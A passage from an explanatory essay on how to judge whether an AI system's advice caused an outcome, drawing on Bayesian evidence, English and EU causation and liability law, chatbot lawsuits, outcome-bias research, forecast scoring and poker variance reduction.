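These details have very different likelihood ratios. The bills against rioting are weak evidence, because all three explanations would lead us to expect some response to the recent series of riots in the cities. The timing is strong evidence against public resentment as the original cause, since the proposals came first. The change in funding also counts against that explanation, because few voters would have known or cared how Washington paid for policing. But a fourth explanation, that conservatives generally preferred state to federal control, would also account for the change. Wang acknowledges that calling a provision "designed for racial control" already involves interpreting it.

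The same approach can help with the minister. Suppose the AI system recommended a 17.5% devaluation with an exemption for imported medicines, and the minister's order contains both. If a match this close is 70% likely when the advice shaped the order and 2% likely when it did not, the likelihood ratio is 35, which raises the probability that the advice shaped the order from 50% to 97%. The investigator would first have to check that the minister hadn't included both details in the question put to the system.

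The match shows that the advice shaped the order, but the silent adviser might have recommended a devaluation of 20%. In that case, the currency would have been devalued without the AI system's advice, but not by 17.5%. The system could then be credited with any benefit of choosing 17.5% over 20%, which might be very little, and with the exemption if the adviser would have left it out.

Wang sees this as an advantage of looking at details. He cites the philosopher Matthew Rellihan, who argues that backups are common in human affairs because people look for another route when one is blocked. If so, the but-for test will often reject real causes in history, and the details of an outcome may reveal a cause that the test misses. These details show which process produced the outcome, so they are better evidence of what produced it than of the difference a cause made.

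### Settling for "contribution"

People who evaluate aid programmes face this problem whenever a donor asks whether its money worked. Many begin with a theory of change, a list of the steps by which the programme should produce its result. In a simplified example that Wang repeats, a campaign leads local groups in Ghana to press for free health care, the public learns what is wrong with the existing system and demands something better, officials come to support the idea, and the government changes its policy. Evaluators look for evidence of each step and ask whether something else, such as an election or an economic boom, explains the result better.

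Unlike historians, people evaluating an AI-advised decision can choose what to record before anything happens. A ministry could ask the minister to write down a preferred policy before anyone consults the AI system. A minister who wanted to be able to blame the system later could write "undecided", so officials would also need to keep dated copies of every draft.

If the evidence supports the steps, evaluators usually conclude that the programme contributed to the outcome, meaning that it was one of the causes. They don't say how much less would have happened without it. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, a research organisation in London, explains that the method can show how and why a particular cause produced an effect, but can't estimate a programme's net effect.

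A decision can contribute to an outcome without making much difference to it. An evaluator might follow a student from a scholarship to a degree and find good evidence at every stage that the scholarship contributed. But the student might have graduated without it by paying for the same course with a loan. Or the student might have taken a place that another student would have filled, in which case the scholarship may not have increased the number of graduates.

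For the same reason, an evaluator could truthfully report that the AI system's advice contributed to the devaluation even if the silent adviser would have secured the same order on the same day. This would satisfy the parliamentary committee, but not a ministry deciding whether the system was worth its price.

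## How do courts decide what a piece of advice caused?

A judge in a claim for damages has to decide who bears the loss, even when nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. Courts have developed rules for such cases. Most of the cases below are English, though other common-law countries use similar rules.

### More likely than not

Civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant must show that an alleged fact is more likely true than not. The same standard applies to the but-for test. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021), a guide from a British law firm, explains that the claimant must show that the damage probably would not have occurred without the defendant's breach of duty.

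The guide's example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969). According to PolyU's summary, three night watchmen drank tea, began vomiting and went to a hospital casualty department. The doctor on duty told a nurse by telephone to send them home. One of them died of arsenic poisoning, and his widow sued. The hospital had been negligent, but she lost because the judge found that her husband would have died even if the hospital had admitted him. The Law Gazette explains that doctors could not have given him an antidote in time.

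It isn't enough to show that proper treatment might have helped. Kamal Williams went to a hospital in Bermuda with appendicitis, waited hours for a scan, and developed heart and lung complications. The trial judge found that the complications "might have been avoided" with a prompt scan, but not that they probably would have been, and so awarded Williams only $2,000, for the extra hours of pain. The Privy Council, Bermuda's highest court of appeal, quoted that finding in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016).

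Under the balance of probabilities, a claimant receives full damages if the probability of causation is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. In Hotson (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury. He had a 75% chance of permanent disability even with prompt treatment, so the delay deprived him of a 25% chance of recovery. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages, but the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, awarded him nothing for the disability.

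By this standard, a court would find that the recovery in the devaluation example did not depend on the AI system's advice, given the 30% chance that it did. At 60%, the top of the range, the court would treat the dependence as certain.

A court that treats each probable link in a claim as certain can accept a claim that is probably false. If there is a 60% chance that the advice changed the minister's decision, and a 60% chance that the decision changed the outcome, a judge who considers each link separately will find both proved. Yet if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. A judge can avoid it by asking whether the whole claim is more likely than not to be true, but lawyers usually argue each link separately.

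### When there are many causes

The but-for test would let too many people escape liability if courts always applied it. One long-standing exception covers harm that builds up from several sources. In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from inhaling silica dust. Most of the dust came from hammers, which was not his employers' fault, but some came from grinders, and the employers should have extracted that dust. He could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords held that he only had to prove that the grinder dust had contributed materially to the disease, meaning that its contribution was too large to ignore.

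Williams eventually won on the same basis. His infection had worsened over about six hours, partly because of the hospital's delay, and the Privy Council held that the delay had materially contributed to the damage to his heart and lungs. He kept his $60,000 award. Lawyers still disagree about whether this reasoning is an exception to the but-for test or a way of satisfying it.

The UK Supreme Court made a much larger departure in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), decided during the Covid pandemic. Many small businesses were insured against losses from a notifiable disease, often only if it occurred within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the Covid cases inside any one circle, because there were so many outside it. But the same argument applies to every circle,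 so it implies that no group of local cases caused the restrictions.

The court compared the pandemic to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough, an example that the blog post *The law of causation* credits to the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. No single push was necessary or sufficient. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/8, because seven others would have to stop pushing before that person's push made the difference. The court held that every case of Covid that had occurred by the date of a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure. A business therefore only had to show at least one case inside its circle.

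One insurer suggested comparing the cases inside the circle with those outside and paying only if the two groups were similarly important. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*, the judges asked whether the share inside would have to be 50%, 40%, 30% or something else, and found nothing in the policies that set a figure. Under this test, a few more cases outside the circle could also have left a business without cover, even if the restrictions would have been the same.

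Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment in 2021, held that they had been wrong to accept the same kind of argument a decade earlier. In the earlier case, a hurricane had damaged a New Orleans hotel, and the insurer argued that the hotel would have lost its guests anyway because the city around it was in ruins. Leggatt was one of the arbitrators who agreed, and Hamblen upheld their decision as a judge.

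If twenty advisers recommend a devaluation, and the minister would have acted on the word of any thirteen, each adviser is like one of the people pushing the bus. But in a negligence claim, a court might not treat each adviser as a cause. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, maintains that causation is a question of fact, separate from responsibility. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It said that whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. In Arch, the answer depended on what the insurers had agreed to cover, whether or not anyone was at fault.

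### Would statistics settle a single case?

Judges usually have to estimate these probabilities from witnesses and documents. Even statistics from an ideal experiment often give only a range for them.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly choose 1,000 of 2,000 borrowers to receive the same financial advice from an AI system. Within two years, 300 of those who received the advice have defaulted on their loans, compared with 120 of the 1,000 who did not receive it. One of the 300 sues. What is the chance that this borrower would have avoided default without the advice?

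This is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits that data can place on it. If nothing distorts the comparison between the groups, the limits are:

- Lowest value = (rate with the cause − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cause, or zero if that is negative
- Highest value = (1 − rate without the cause) ÷ rate with the cause, or 100% if that is smaller

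For the borrowers, the lowest value is (30% − 12%) ÷ 30%, which is 60%. The second formula gives 88% ÷ 30%, which is more than 100%, so the highest value is 100%.

About 120 of the advised borrowers would have defaulted anyway, but as with the 200 countries, the trial doesn't show which ones. Tian and Pearl call the assumption that a cause never prevents the outcome "monotonicity". If it holds, the advice kept nobody from defaulting, so all 120 are among the 300 who defaulted. The advice then caused the other 180 defaults, and the answer is exactly 60%.

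These limits are the best the data allow without further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another can narrow them. Suppose 60 of the 300 defaulters had ignored the advice, and the advice could harm only those who followed it. Those 60 would have defaulted anyway, so they account for half of the 120. At most 60 of the 240 defaulters who followed the advice would have defaulted without it, so the lower limit for them rises from 60% to 75%. Evidence about whether this borrower followed the advice therefore matters even when the statistics are perfect.

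#### The doubled-risk rule

The lowest value for the probability of necessity is also 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it. When the relative risk is above 2, as it is for the borrowers (2.5), the probability of necessity must be above 50%. This is the basis of a rule of thumb, common in American cases about drugs and chemicals, that a doubled risk means "more likely than not". In the imaginary trial of 200 countries, devaluation doubled the chance of recovery, so the bottom of that range was exactly 50%.

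Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because it uses the lowest possible value for the probability of necessity. A relative risk above 2 is enough to show that causation was probable, but causation can also be probable when the relative risk is lower. If the risk rises by half, for example, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, as long as the outcome is fairly uncommon. A court that rejects every claim with a relative risk below 2 assumes that the cause never prevents the outcome for anyone.

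The rule also assumes that the two groups are comparable, which they seldom are outside a randomized trial. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain may already be sicker than people who don't, and would then have worse outcomes even if the advice were harmless.

Even a perfect clinical trial can mislead a court when the patient chose the treatment. In an example from Tian and Pearl, Mr A takes a drug by choice and dies. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The excess risk suggests only a 12.5% chance that the drug was necessary for his death. Outside the trial, where half the patients choose the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

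Combining the two studies changes the answer. The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 of every 1,000 patients would die. Outside the trial, half of all patients don't take the drug, and deaths among them alone amount to 14 of every 1,000 patients overall. None of the users who died would therefore have died without the drug, so the probability that it was necessary for Mr A's death is 100%.

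Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and a small change in them would alter the result greatly. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the lowest value would fall from 100% to zero. A real trial of advice is unlikely to be precise enough for a court to rely on a difference that small.

Studies can also miss effects on timing, a problem the epidemiologist Sander Greenland has stressed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people will develop a disease by age 70 whatever happens, but exposure to a chemical gives it to them ten years earlier. A study that counts cases at 70 will find 100 per 1,000 in both the exposed and unexposed groups, a relative risk of 1, although the chemical brought forward every case in the exposed group. A study of whether countries devalue within a year could similarly miss advice that only moved a devaluation from the autumn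 to the spring.

Some lawyers object to using bare statistics at all. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. A spectator chosen at random has a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in, but few people think the organiser should win a case against one of them on that evidence alone. In Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), an asbestos case, several judges of the UK Supreme Court were also wary of deciding what had happened to one person from statistics about a population.

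These objections make the doubled-risk rule a poor way to reject claims. It is more useful as a starting point for someone who can add evidence about the individual, such as the borrower who followed the advice.

### Reliance and lost chances

A person who sues an adviser over a decision has to show reliance, meaning that the advice was a real reason for the decision, though not necessarily the only one. In JEB Fasteners v Marks Bloom (1983), a company took over another after seeing accounts that the auditors had prepared negligently. The buyer lost its case because it mainly wanted the services of the other company's two directors and would have gone ahead even if it had known the true figures.

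A minister who had already decided to devalue, and consulted the AI system only for cover, could not show reliance either. In the case of the silent adviser, the minister did rely on the system's recommendation, but a court would also ask what would have happened if the system had given competent advice. The comparison so far has been with what would have happened if the minister had never consulted the system. If competent advice would have been a warning against devaluing, the minister would have had both that warning and the adviser's recommendation to devalue, and the court would have to decide which one the minister would have followed.

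Sometimes good advice would have helped only if a third party had cooperated. In Allied Maples v Simmons and Simmons (1995), the retailer Allied Maples was buying a group of shops. Its solicitors failed to warn the company that a change to the contract had removed its protection against liabilities on old leases. Those liabilities later cost it money. A warning would have helped only if Allied Maples had asked the seller to restore the protection and the seller had agreed.

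The Court of Appeal required the client to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked, but to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed. The court would then reduce the damages to reflect that chance.

We can apply this rule to a version of the devaluation that turns out badly. Suppose the AI system wrongly tells the minister that no foreign lender would help. The minister devalues, and the country loses $10 billion that a loan would have saved. Assume that the country could sue the system's developer as it could sue a firm of solicitors.

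| Chance that the minister would have asked for a loan | Chance that the lender would have agreed | Damages under Allied Maples | Loss multiplied by both chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | $3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 60% | 70% | $7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 40% | 70% | Nothing | $2.8 billion |

The country recovers $3 billion in the first row, where competent advice would have had only an 18% chance of saving the money, but nothing in the third row, where the chance is 28%. Under this rule, recovery depends heavily on whether the minister's own chance of acting is just above or just below 50%.

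The usual defence of the rule is that clients can testify about what they would have done, while a third party may never appear in court. But a client who has lost money has good reason to say, and perhaps believe, that a warning would have changed their decision. Courts therefore look for evidence from before the loss, such as how the client responded to earlier warnings.

Allied Maples is hard to reconcile with Hotson, in which the boy received nothing for losing a 25% chance of recovery. One way to distinguish them is that the boy's lost chance depended on how his injury would have developed, while the retailer's depended on what someone else would have decided.

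This distinction would be hard to apply to a national economy. Whether growth would have returned without a devaluation depends on the choices of millions of exporters, lenders and shoppers, but economists usually treat those choices together as the behaviour of a system. If there was a 50% chance that a loss depended on the devaluation, a court following Allied Maples might award half of the loss, while a court following Hotson would award nothing because the chance must be greater than 50%.

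### When the client's own choice breaks the chain

An adviser may escape liability if the client makes a free and informed choice that leads to the harm. Lawyers say such a choice breaks the chain of causation. In McKew v Holland (1969), an employer's negligence had left a man with a leg that sometimes gave way. He chose to go down a steep staircase without a handrail or help, jumped when his leg failed, and broke his ankle. The House of Lords held that his unreasonable choice, not the employer's negligence, had caused the second injury.

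A person's later choice can relieve someone else of liability only if that choice was free. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), a man became severely depressed after an accident at work and killed himself. The House of Lords held his employer liable for his death because his depression had impaired his judgment. In Reeves v Commissioner of Police (1999), a prisoner of sound mind killed himself in a cell. The police were still liable because they had a duty to guard against his suicide, but the court halved the damages because of his own part in the death.

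Reeves helps to explain why following advice doesn't usually break the chain of causation. An adviser's job is to inform a choice, so an adviser who gets the facts wrong can't easily blame the client for relying on them. If the AI system misread a table and told the minister that reserves were nearly exhausted, the minister's decision was free but uninformed on the point that mattered.

The case would be different if an official had spotted the misread table and told the minister, who went ahead for other reasons. The minister's choice would then be informed, and the minister would also struggle to show reliance. A standard notice that the system can make mistakes would matter much less, because it would not reveal this one. The notice could still support an argument that the minister was careless not to check the figure.

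Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, the law limits which losses an adviser has to pay for. Lord Hoffmann gave a well-known example in a 1996 case about property valuers. A mountaineer asks a doctor about his knee, and the doctor negligently tells him it is fit. He goes on an expedition he would otherwise have skipped and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The injury would not have happened but for the advice, but the doctor is not liable, because the advice was not meant to protect him from that kind of injury. Similarly, an AI system asked only for a reserves figure would not be answerable for every later consequence of a devaluation, even one that a correct figure would have prevented.

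### The law on AI systems

A claim over bad economic advice can fail before a court considers causation. As the UK Supreme Court noted in Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance (2024), claimants normally can't recover pure economic loss in negligence, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Advisers such as solicitors and accountants are an exception when they take responsibility for their advice to a particular client. It is far from clear that the developer of a general-purpose chatbot takes that responsibility for the answers it gives to strangers.

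The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products will make some claims about AI easier to prove. It counts software as a product, whether or not the developer charges for it, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the date as after 9 December because it summarises the original text, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

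A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can require the defendant to hand over relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in an understandable form. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the damage.
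- **Typical damage:** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Excessive difficulty:** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Suppose an AI health assistant tells a patient to take ten times the normal dose of a medicine, and the patient suffers the kind of poisoning that an overdose causes. If the court accepts that the assistant was defective, it will presume that the defect caused the poisoning. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that the patient never read the answer, or that a pharmacist had supplied the wrong tablets.

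Under the directive, other people's part in the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. This applies, for example, when a doctor accepts the assistant's mistaken dose and prescribes it. If the patient was at fault, however, the court may reduce or refuse damages.

None of this would help in the devaluation case. Only individuals, not companies or governments, can claim for their own losses. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the data also have a private use. An injured person can claim lost earnings resulting from the injury, but a citizen whose savings buy less after a devaluation has suffered a purely economic loss, which the directive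 does not cover. National law may still allow such a claim on another basis.

It is also uncertain when bad advice makes a product defective. In a 2021 case under the earlier directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software, so a chatbot's developer is in a weaker position than a newspaper publisher, but courts have not yet decided how much weaker.

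The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims that someone was at fault and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

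Even if it had become law, the AI Liability Directive would have helped little in a dispute about advice. Its preamble excluded cases where an AI system only gave information or advice that a person took into account before acting. The Commission reasoned that the harm could then be traced to a human act, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is true of the link between the minister's decision and the economy. But someone who blames the AI system also has to prove that its recommendation changed the decision, and tracing the harm to the minister doesn't prove that.

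### Chatbots in court

At least one tribunal has found that a chatbot's answer caused a user to lose money. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man travelling after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia accepted that he had relied on the answer and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known to trust one page over another.

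No court appears to have decided yet, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot's output caused a death or injury. The best-known case began in October 2024, when the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reports that a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and let her argue that the chatbot was a defective product. At that stage a court only considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

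The companies then settled this case and one over the death of a 13-year-old girl, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. In *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted only one settlement, along with more than a dozen cases against OpenAI over deaths and other harms.

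The same two articles discuss a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, not anything she had read or watched. People suing AI companies can make similar arguments about a chatbot's design. But if they claim that a particular answer led to a particular act, they still have to show what the user would have done without that answer. John Wihbey, a professor at Northeastern University, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* that such a causal theory is "not that easy" to prove.

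Some cases also involve a crime by the user. In one lawsuit, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against it.

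In a case closer to ordinary advice, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lungs), according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. To prove causation, he would ordinarily have to show that he relied on the advice, that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner, and that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the embolism. The chat records may help him prove the first two, but Barnett's widow lost because she could not prove a point like the third.

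## Can a decision be judged without knowing what it caused?

Even if nobody can establish what advice caused, we can ask whether it was good advice when the adviser gave it. A doctor who recommends an operation with a 92% survival rate has not made a mistake just because the patient is among the 8% who die. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet, so we should judge it by the stakes and the odds, not by how it turned out.

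Information can improve a decision only if it arrives before the decision is made, so a drought after the devaluation doesn't make the advice any worse. A minister who returned to the morning of the decision with the same papers and no knowledge of the drought would have no reason to choose differently.

### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept that a result is sometimes evidence about the quality of a decision. If we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster such as a space shuttle accident is some evidence of carelessness. A result can also be useful for later decisions, just as drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck helps us estimate what else is in it. But if we already know everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, the result should not change our opinion of the decision, and the tendency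 to let it do so is called outcome bias.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated decisions in 15 short medical cases. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the figure of 70 applies to survivors, he would live 13.8 more years on average with the operation (92% of 15) and 10 without it, so operating seems reasonable.

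The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when a physician chose the operation and it succeeded, but −0.05 when the same physician made the same choice and the man died.

Medical cases are rarely this simple, and some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). Because everyone knew the odds, hindsight bias can't easily explain these differences.

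Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. In the 1988 study, each student had seen both endings, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In the new study, each person saw only one ending, as people usually do in real life. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was wider when the physician made the decision (1.81 and 0.45) than when the patient did (1.76 and 0.90).

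The two studies differ on whether people regard this as a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, though those seven showed the bias too. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and they still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. Most of the others thought it was proper to consider the outcome, so telling them to be fair might not change their ratings. The replication used a single scenario and had no group that wasn't told the result, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

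### Company directors and their advisers

Judges who review a failed business decision also know how it turned out. American company law reduces the risk of outcome bias by limiting what they review. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith and on proper information, and does not judge whether their decision was wise. In Shlensky v Wrigley (1968), a shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs were losing money because the club's president refused to install lights for night baseball. An Illinois appeals court rejected the claim without deciding whether lights would have paid for themselves.

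The business judgment rule protects directors only if they made the decision properly. In Smith v Van Gorkom (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without a written valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the buyer was offering far more than the market price. Delaware courts also apply stricter standards in some situations, such as when directors have a conflict of interest. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls the two main ones enhanced scrutiny and entire fairness.

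Directors can win in court even if their decision was poor by the standard they are supposed to meet. A Delaware opinion in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the standard of conduct, which sets out how directors should behave, from the standard of review, which is always more forgiving and which courts use to decide whether directors are liable.

Directors can also protect themselves by relying on experts. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute covers directors who rely in good faith on advisers they reasonably believe to be competent and whom the company chose with reasonable care. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that the section does not cover blind reliance.

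An AI system probably doesn't count as such an expert, because the statute refers to a "person". California's version lets directors rely on officers, employees, lawyers, accountants, other experts and board committees, and National Law Review asks whether a report produced by AI can fit that list. In Estonia, the lawyers Hansson and Palgi argue that an expert's opinion can help a director's defence even if it later proves wrong, but that a director can't rely on a language model in the same way.

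Directors who consult an AI system lose only the special protection for relying on experts. They can still argue that they informed themselves properly, and the system's analysis may be part of how they did so. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, expect AI to make the duty to gather enough information and use it validly more important. A board might eventually have to explain why it did not consult an AI system.

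A company could also ask its finance director to check the system's analysis and present it as a report. The board would then be relying on an officer, which the statute allows. But if the finance director only passes on the output, no human has exercised judgment. Montagnani and Passador (2026) conclude that courts should defer to directors only when AI tools support human judgment instead of replacing it. Otherwise, they argue, the business judgment rule would protect directors who had given up making decisions.

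A board choosing a human expert with reasonable care might look at the person's qualifications and past work. For an AI system, the board would want evidence of how well the system had advised on similar decisions. If the system has advised on only one such decision, the board has very little evidence.

### How much does one result say about an adviser?

Suppose good advisers succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50%, and we think an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. If the adviser makes one recommendation and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 70/50, or 1.4, so the probability that the adviser is good rises from 50% to 58%. If it fails, the ratio is 30/50 and the probability falls to 38%. Even if good advisers never failed, one success would raise the probability only to 67%.

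An adviser would need nine successes in a row to bring the probability that it is good above 95%, and most good advisers will not manage that because they fail 30% of the time. If a good adviser succeeds at exactly the expected rate, the probability is 69% after 10 decisions (seven successes), 84% after 20 and 96% after 40. Few finance ministers will ever devalue a currency twice, so an adviser on devaluation is unlikely to build up a record that long.

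A single failure can be much stronger evidence about an adviser if competent advisers almost never fail. Suppose good advisers avoid disaster 99% of the time and poor ones 90%. If an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor, a success raises the probability that they are good only from 50% to 52%, but a disaster lowers it to 9%. This is why a bridge collapse is a good reason to investigate the engineer, while a recession, which can follow even competent advice, is a poor reason to dismiss an economist.

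These figures apply when we know only how the advice turned out. To learn more from a single decision, we would need to look at something besides the final result.

### Scoring forecasts along the way

A ministry could ask the AI system for dated forecasts, with probabilities, of what will happen in the months after the decision. A recommendation to devalue, for example, depends on expectations about reserves, exports and inflation. The ministry can check forecasts of these long before anyone knows whether growth has returned.

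The usual measure is the Brier score, which Lee and colleagues used to score the Freeciv forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the invented example below, the ministry's economists answer the same five questions as the AI system.

| Forecast | AI system | Economists | Did it happen? | System's score | Economists' score |
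| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserves stop falling within a month | 90% | 60% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Export orders rise by 5% within three months | 80% | 50% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Inflation stays below 8% for six months | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| No bank fails within six months | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Unemployment falls within nine months | 60% | 50% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
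| Average | | | | 0.142 | 0.172 |

The system did better overall, but its inflation forecast was much worse than the economists'. This matters because inflation is one of the main dangers of a devaluation.

Forecasters also get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

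Five forecasts are still not many. The system gave the five outcomes a combined probability of 11.7% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6), and the economists gave them 7.2%. If we start with even odds on whose view of the economy is better, the ratio of these probabilities, 1.62, raises the system's chance to 62%. This is slightly stronger evidence than a single success gave us about an adviser. Twenty forecasts with the same pattern would raise the chance to 87%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because one shock to the economy can affect many forecasts at once.

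The adviser should not choose the questions alone, because easy questions produce good scores. More seriously, the ministry can score only forecasts about what happens after a devaluation. If the system also predicted that reserves would run out by June under the fixed rate, nobody can check that once the minister has devalued. A good score shows that the system accurately forecast what followed the devaluation, but it is only indirect evidence that its forecasts for the fixed rate were sound.

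Researchers have begun to collect forecasts of this kind. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted the results of real businesses. Earlier work often checked whether AI systems agreed with experts, but the two can share biases. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) also warns that agreement with experts is not the same as strategic success.

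### Subtracting the luck

Poker players have the same difficulty as the ministry, because a good player can lose for days with bad cards. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. It lost by a margin professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to remove much of the luck in a player's result. The method estimates how good the player's position was before and after each chance event, such as the deal of a card. It then subtracts from the final result any improvement beyond what was expected, and adds back any shortfall.

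Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100, depending on the last card. The bet is worth 60 chips on average. A rough model values the position at 80 chips after a good card and −60 after a bad one, so its average value before the card is 52 chips (80% of 80, minus 20% of 60). The correction is 52 minus the model's value after the card that is dealt.

| Last card | Chance | Actual result | Correction | Corrected result |
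| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 80% | 100 | 52 − 80 = −28 | 72 |
| Bad | 20% | −100 | 52 + 60 = 112 | 12 |
| Average | | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The model's values were wrong, but the average is still exactly 60 because the corrections cancel out over many hands. The difference between a lucky and an unlucky result has shrunk from 200 chips to 60. With a perfect model, both corrected results would be 60, so a single hand would show what the bet was worth.

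AIVAT makes similar corrections for a player's own random choices, if the researchers know the player's strategy. It also averages over the other cards the player could have held, keeping the opponent's actions the same. In a test on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, it cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips per hand to 8. The number of hands needed to reach a conclusion depends on the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT reduced the hands needed by a factor of more than ten. Researchers later used it to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

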